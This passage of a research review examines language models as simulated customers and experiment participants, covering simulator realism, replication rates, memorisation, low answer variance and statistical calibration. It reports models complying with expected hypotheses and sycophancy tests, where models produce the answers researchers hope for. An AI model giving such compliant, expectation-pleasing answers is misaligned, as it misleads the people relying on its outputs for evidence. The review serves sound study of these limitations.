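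Luna reacted much more than real users did to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna objected 16.2% of the time if another model judged the claim correct and 58.1% of the time if it judged the claim incorrect. Real users objected 7.2% and 12.2% of the time. Luna thus often disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold. A simulator like this is poorly suited to testing sycophancy because it objects mostly when the assistant is wrong, so it rarely tests whether the assistant will defend a correct answer. Researchers can avoid this by telling the simulator to keep arguing, as in the 25-turn tests of whether models hold their position, but then they can't learn how often real users would object.

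### How well do the repairs work?

Prompting models to behave more realistically has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of its messages containing polite expressions fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings.

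A prompt that makes a simulator behave more like one group of customers can make it behave less like another. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

Four models that other researchers had trained to act like users or to sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on Zhou and colleagues' index. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and people compared with one another scored 92.7. Agents succeeded less often with these four models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the tasks. One of the four models sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues did not train a simulator on their own human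 conversations, because they needed those for the comparison.

The most promising fix is to fit personas to data from real people. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) start with a program that writes ten personas for each task. With a given persona, the simulator might leave out the order number at first or answer only one question at a time. After the simulated conversations, the researchers measure 19 features, such as message length and how often the user asks for clarification. They score the program on how human a classifier rates these features and on how well the personas cover the range of real behaviour. A language model then rewrites the program, and the process repeats with the best versions.

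On the shop tasks, the resulting personas overlapped with 79% of the human distribution of these features, compared with 56% for the standard simulator. The process had optimised these same features, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of realism. But raters who did not know the conversations' source judged the customers with the new personas to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator. This test used only 16 raters and 87 conversations.

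Chopra and colleagues also trained one agent on conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. If each agent had about half of the chats, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 points, so the 7-point gap could be chance. Comparing the agents within each task showed a larger advantage for the one trained on the mixture, with about twice the odds of success. The method needs real conversations from the same field, which a company testing a new kind of service may not have.

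When Huang showed Luna how three real users had replied in similar situations, its rate of pushback came closer to the human level, but it still objected equally often after challenges and endorsements. A prompt with instructions to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, raised Luna's sensitivity to 12 points, close to the 10 points among real users in that sample. However, because the prompt explicitly called for this reaction, Luna may simply have followed the instruction. Luna also disputed wrong challenges almost as often as before (52.0% instead of 53.7%), so the limit on its knowledge worked only partly.

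None of these repairs has produced a simulator that matches people in behaviour, reactions and task outcomes. Chopra and colleagues measured how customers communicate while pursuing a fixed goal, so their personas may still give up on that goal less readily than real customers do.

### How a simulator can pick the wrong winner

A cooperative simulator can make a weak agent look good, and it can also reverse a comparison between two agents if one benefits more from cooperation. In an invented example, 90% of simulated customers give all the details at once, but only 40% of real customers do. Agent A works quickly but handles missing information badly, while agent B is slower but asks for what it needs. Agent A could then do better than agent B in the simulation and worse with real customers.

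| Customers | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Those who give all the details | 90% | 80% |
| Those who leave details out | 40% | 65% |
| Simulated mix (90% give all) | 85% | 78.5% |
| Real mix (40% give all) | 60% | 71% |

The company would choose agent A on the basis of the simulation, and its customers would be worse off.

There is little direct evidence of such reversals. Chopra and colleagues write that earlier studies found them, citing Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues among others, but those two teams each tested only one agent with people. The choice of simulator can still change an agent's score enough to matter. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so agents tested with different simulators can't be compared fairly.

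In the matchmaking chats, simulated customers also distorted the comparison between sales tactics. Real customers considered the offer in 45% of their messages after a sales pitch and 41% after an attempt to close the deal. Simulated customers given Chen's original prompt did so in 75% and 52%. A company that trained its sales agent on these simulated customers would teach it to pitch far more than real customers' responses justify.

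Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. In the invented example, about 300 conversations between people and each agent would usually be enough to detect that agent B is better.

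## If models are compliant, why do some simulated experiments match human results?

A compliant model and an accurate one often give the same answer. Researchers mostly test hypotheses they believe, and journals mostly publish the ones that were supported. A model that produced the results researchers hoped for would therefore match a large share of published experiments. Several large comparisons have found such matches, but their value as evidence of accuracy depends on how the models produced them.

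### The case for simulated participants

Simulated participants appeal to researchers mainly because experiments on people are slow and expensive. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) note in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* that some field experiments, which test a treatment in everyday life instead of a laboratory, take months or years. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, list other benefits that supporters hope for. Models could stand in for elites and small minorities whom researchers rarely reach, finish questionnaires that would exhaust a person, or answer as people would have in decades that lack survey data.

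The most modest proposal is to use models for pilot studies. A researcher can run a draft of her experiment on a model to find instructions that participants might misread, or to drop the weakest of twenty fundraising letters before paying anyone to read one. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because people still take part in the real experiment.

One proposal is to simulate experiments that would harm real participants, such as riskier versions of the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Nobody has human results to check such simulations against. In simulated obedience studies, such as Aher and colleagues' version of Milgram's experiment, the model's compliance can also look like the simulated participant's obedience.

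### How often do simulated experiments match?

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4 take part in 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. It is a main effect if a child's story raises donations, and an interaction if the story raises them more among parents than among other people. Hullman and colleagues report that in a later version of the study, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

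*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a similar pattern in research on media. Simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions also replicate less often in studies with human participants, partly because they take larger samples to detect, so the gap is not entirely due to the models.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the largest test of this kind with survey experiments. It covers 70 preregistered American experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 answered as fictional participants with a given age, education, party and other traits, and the researchers compared its answers between the experimental groups. In the working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science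 Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

Predictions can correlate highly with true effects and still get their sizes wrong. For example, predictions of 4, 8 and 12 points correlate perfectly with true effects of 2, 4 and 6 points, but each is double the true effect. GPT-4 overestimated the effects about twofold, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* in the German newspaper taz, although human forecasters made the same kind of error. GPT-4's predictions were also much less accurate for 15 large studies with field experiments.

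Newer models don't all exaggerate. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. Three models then answered as if they were the same people, and Hoq and Weninger analysed all the answers in the same way.

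| Who rated the headlines | Share of variation due to the label | Extra points for headlines favouring one's own side over the other |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | 0.00 |

All three models reacted to the label in the same direction as people. GPT-5.2's reaction was also close in size, but the label's share in Llama's ratings was 56 times its share in people's. A label showing how accurate a headline is practically supplies the answer, so a very compliant model should react strongly to it. Llama's result fits that explanation, but it comes from one small model and one experiment.

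Other researchers ask the model to predict an experiment's result instead of having it play the participants. Chen, Hu and Lu took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, a model read a description of the experiment and chose between the true conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, but if few of the true conclusions were null results, a model that never chose "no relationship" and guessed between the other two options would be right about 50% of the time.

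Accuracy averaged 78%, but it also varied sharply between conclusions. The model was right almost every time on 71% of them and wrong almost every time on 18%, so asking it again would not have revealed its errors. Chen, Hu and Lu link the errors to subjects such as ethnicity and ethical dilemmas, but the subjects and their tone explained less than 8% of the differences in accuracy. A researcher therefore can't tell from the topic alone whether the model will consistently get her experiment wrong.

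### Three ways to reach the same result

A model can match a human result because it has learned from its training text how people behave in similar situations. It can also recall the published result, or guess the hypothesis and give the expected answer. Such guessing may be why gpt-oss-120B conformed more than people do when Bose named Asch's experiment.

These explanations predict the same thing for a well-known experiment that worked, which is why a match with one is so hard to interpret. They predict different things for other experiments:

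| How the model produces its answers | Published effect | Unpublished effect | Unpublished experiment that found no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has learned how people behave | Match | Match | Match |
| It recalls the result | Match | No reason to match | No reason to match |
| It supplies the expected result | Match | Match | Finds an effect that people don't show |

Unpublished experiments therefore test for recall, and null results test for guessing the hypothesis. Researchers have made much more progress with the first test.

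Many of the studies in the *Nature* archive came out after GPT-4's training data ended. Chen, Hu and Lu also found that GPT-4o, whose data ended in October 2023, predicted papers from 2024 better than those from any other year. The 2024 result is weaker evidence against memorization than it seems, because economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six models forecast the results of economics experiments from the plans that researchers had filed in advance. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ends in April 2026, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released from May onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt looked for the first public appearance of each result, including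 in talks, abstracts and news reports, and excluded papers because of earlier disclosures. None of the models reported recalling a result from the papers she kept, though they did recall some from the papers she excluded.

Recall is therefore unlikely to explain these forecasts. It is harder to rule out that the models guessed the hypothesis, because researchers often state in their plans what they expect to find. But a hypothesis usually gives only the direction of an effect, and the models also predicted a good part of its size. Their uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time.

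These forecasts are the best evidence so far that models have learned something general about how people respond to treatments. But well-documented experiments may be the easiest to predict, and a model that forecasts well may not simulate participants well. GPT-6 Astra was predicting how other people would respond, so it had no role to play and no experimenter to comply with. Researchers could test how much the role matters by having one model forecast the results of unpublished experiments in some sessions and take part in the same experiments in others.

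The evidence from null results is much less favourable. According to Hullman and colleagues, models in the later version of Cui's study produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulation that produced significant results for 80% of real effects and 83% of nonexistent ones would replicate most of the literature, but a significant result from it would not be evidence that an effect is real.

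The 83% figure is for the worst model, and some of the human studies that found no effect may have had samples too small to detect a real one. The figure also doesn't prove that the models guessed the hypotheses, because a large simulated sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. The direction of the false results would help to separate these two causes. Most would go in the predicted direction if the models were supplying what researchers expected, but only about half would if the samples were merely too sensitive.

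### What happens in a less familiar game?

Another way to reduce recall is to choose an experiment that few people have written about. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player gets the amount they ask for, plus 20 more if they ask for one shekel less than the other player. Asking for 20 guarantees the most. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The amount a player asks for therefore indicates how many steps ahead they think.

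The typical human player asked for 17, three steps down from 20. Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models from early 2024, and none reproduced the human distribution. The more advanced models nearly always asked for 20 or 19, while GPT-3.5's answers varied more than people's.

The models also reacted differently from people to changes in the rules, which matters more for an experiment than their average answer. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People then choose 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered as before. In another variant, people's choices hardly change, but GPT-3.5's and Claude 3 Sonnet's changed markedly.

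Earlier studies found that models think at least as many steps ahead as people in a classic game that tests the same kind of reasoning as the 11–20 game. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the instructions, the models could do so for the classic games but not for the 11–20 game. This suggests that memory explains some of the earlier successes, but doesn't prove it, because the classic games also differ from the 11–20 game in other ways.

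Better prompts and examples of human answers did not close the gap. The only model that matched the human distribution was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on human results from the paper that introduced the game. They believe it was imitating those results and had not learned to reason as people do. Centaur did not match the human distribution, even though it had been trained on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments.

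Current models may play the game quite differently. Their training data may also include newer descriptions of it, including Gao and colleagues' paper, so repeating the test today would be less informative.

### Why are simulated people too alike?

Even when the average effect is right, simulated answers often vary less than people's. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, simulated nine experiments on business decisions, including one in which participants run a shop and decide each day how much stock to order. The models mostly reproduced the hypothesis test results, such as larger orders when owners pay for stock with their own money. But the spread of their answers was often wrong, and they missed the extreme choices some people make.

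Low variation among simulated subjects can make a weak result look strong. Suppose a story raises the average donation by $5 among both real and simulated donors, with 100 donors in each group. If real donations have a standard deviation of $20, the standardised effect is 5 / 20 = 0.25, and the difference isn't statistically significant. If simulated donations have a standard deviation of $10, the effect is 0.5, and the same $5 difference is clearly significant. This could account for some of the false positives in Cui's study. It could also have inflated the figure for Llama in the headline experiment, because the label explains a larger share of the variation when other sources contribute less.

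Short personas add some variety to repeated samples from one model, but the model may fill in missing details with stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study with 3,200 participants from 16 demographic groups, in which models misportrayed the groups and understated the differences within them. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) had already reported a lack of variety in GPT-3.5's answers.

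Zhang and colleagues brought the spread of the models' answers closer to people's by adjusting temperature and similar settings. Asking the models to reason step by step improved the match in some experiments and worsened it in others. Researchers need human answers to know which settings are right, and Cummins's results show that the best settings for one task can be poor for another.

Digital twins are a more ambitious remedy. Each twin represents one real person and draws on detailed information about them, such as their answers to earlier surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that twins answer independently, so twins with similar profiles can give different answers. Simulating people in this much detail can be expensive. Pew created only 6,700 twins for a survey with 8,512 respondents because of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6.

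Results for twins are mixed. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that built twins from long interviews with about 1,000 people. The twins predicted these people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study, which found that twins don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they are based on. Accuracy on a survey is also weak evidence of accuracy in experiments. For example, a twin could correctly predict that a woman gives to charity every year but fail to predict whether a child's story would make her give more.

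### When is a simulation good enough?

Hullman and colleagues think the answer depends on whether the research is exploratory or confirmatory. Researchers use exploratory work to find ideas worth testing, and confirmatory work to test a stated hypothesis and report an estimate with its uncertainty.

A simulation used for exploration only has to do better than choosing at random. Suppose a charity has 100 ideas for letters, of which 10 would work. A simulation selects 8 of these 10 and 40% of the other 90, or 36. The charity then has to test 44 letters on people instead of 100, and the share that would work rises from 10% to 18%. If the simulation selected 83% of the bad ideas, the charity would still have to test 83 letters, and the share that would work would be no higher than 10%.

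Small effects are the hardest to screen with simulations. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues (2024), which got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right. Both errors were on smaller effects, and many effects in social science are small. Using simulations for exploration also becomes harmful if researchers publish the results as findings. In the German newspaper taz, the sociologist Josef Brüderl warns of a degenerative process in which simulated results enter the data used to produce the next simulations.

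Confirmatory research needs more than accurate predictions. Suppose real donors give $20 on average after the plain letter and $22 after the story, while simulated donors give $19 and $23. Each simulated average is $1 off, and the errors cancel out across the two groups, but the story's effect appears to be $4 instead of $2.

The estimate is wrong because the errors differ between the groups. Compliance produces this kind of error when only one group receives the cue. A model can therefore pass a general test of accuracy and still double the estimate of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

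Hullman and colleagues cite a computer simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which 90% of a model's labels were correct. Using these labels in place of human ones still produced an estimate that was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only about 40% of the time.

To replace human subjects with a model safely, a researcher would have to show that the model wasn't trained on the experiment and that its errors don't distort the quantity she is estimating. The second is nearly impossible to show without human answers to the same questions, and a researcher with enough of those wouldn't need the simulation. Most published comparisons fall far short of this standard. Anthis and colleagues (2025) reviewed a sample of 53 studies, and only the working paper behind the *Nature* study compared models with human forecasters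 on new material.

### How to correct a simulation with human data

Instead of assuming that the model is right, a researcher can measure its error on a smaller group of people and subtract it. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. In its simplest form:

corrected effect = simulated effect in the large sample + (human effect − simulated effect in the shared sample)

The shared sample pairs each real participant in the experiment with a simulated counterpart. Suppose a charity simulates 10,000 donors, and the story raises the share who give by 12 points. The charity also sends the letters to 500 real donors. The story raises the share who give by 6 points among them and by 11 points among their simulated counterparts. The corrected effect is 12 + (6 − 11) = 7 points.

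The result is 7 rather than 6 because the 500 donors' simulated counterparts responded slightly less than the large simulated sample (11 points instead of 12). The method treats this gap as evidence that the 500 donors happened to be a little less responsive than donors in general, so it adds one point to the human result. This adjustment makes sense only if differences between simulated people help predict differences between real ones.

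A more flexible version, prediction-powered inference, adds a weight, λ, for how far to rely on the simulation:

corrected effect = human effect + λ × (simulated effect in the large sample − simulated effect in the shared sample)

In the example, the estimate is 6 + λ × (12 − 11). With λ = 1 the result is again 7, and with λ = 0 the charity ignores the simulation and reports 6. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to 0 when the simulated answers barely help predict real people's answers.

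Both versions assume that the real donors come from the same population as the simulated ones, or that the researcher can reweight them to match. The model must not have been trained on the real donors' answers. The samples must also be large enough, because the method removes bias on average over many samples, and any single estimate can still be wrong.

The model doesn't have to be accurate or unbiased, but the gain in precision depends on how well it predicts individuals' answers. With plentiful simulated answers and the best λ, n real people give about as much precision as n / (1 − ρ²) people would without a simulation, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. If that correlation were 0.8, 500 people would give about as much precision as 1,400. The 0.85 correlation in the survey experiments doesn't imply a similar gain, because it compares average effects across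 experiments, and individuals' answers are much harder to predict.

Gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues (2025) added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35.

For the charity, a gain of that size would hardly matter. If about a third of donors give, an estimate from 500 real donors has a margin of error of about 8 points, so an effect of 6 or 7 points could easily be chance. The simulation would reduce that margin by about half a point. To halve the 8-point margin, the charity would need 2,000 real donors without the simulation and nearly 1,800 with it. At this correlation, the simple formula (λ = 1) gives the simulation too much weight and would increase the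 margin to more than 9 points.

Calibration is most useful when human answers are expensive and the model predicts individuals well. Each correction applies only to the experiment it came from. A charity that finds the model exaggerated one letter's effect by 5 points can't subtract 5 points from the next letter's result, because the new letter may give the model a stronger or weaker cue. Calibration is also impossible for experiments that are too dangerous to run on people, because it requires human answers.
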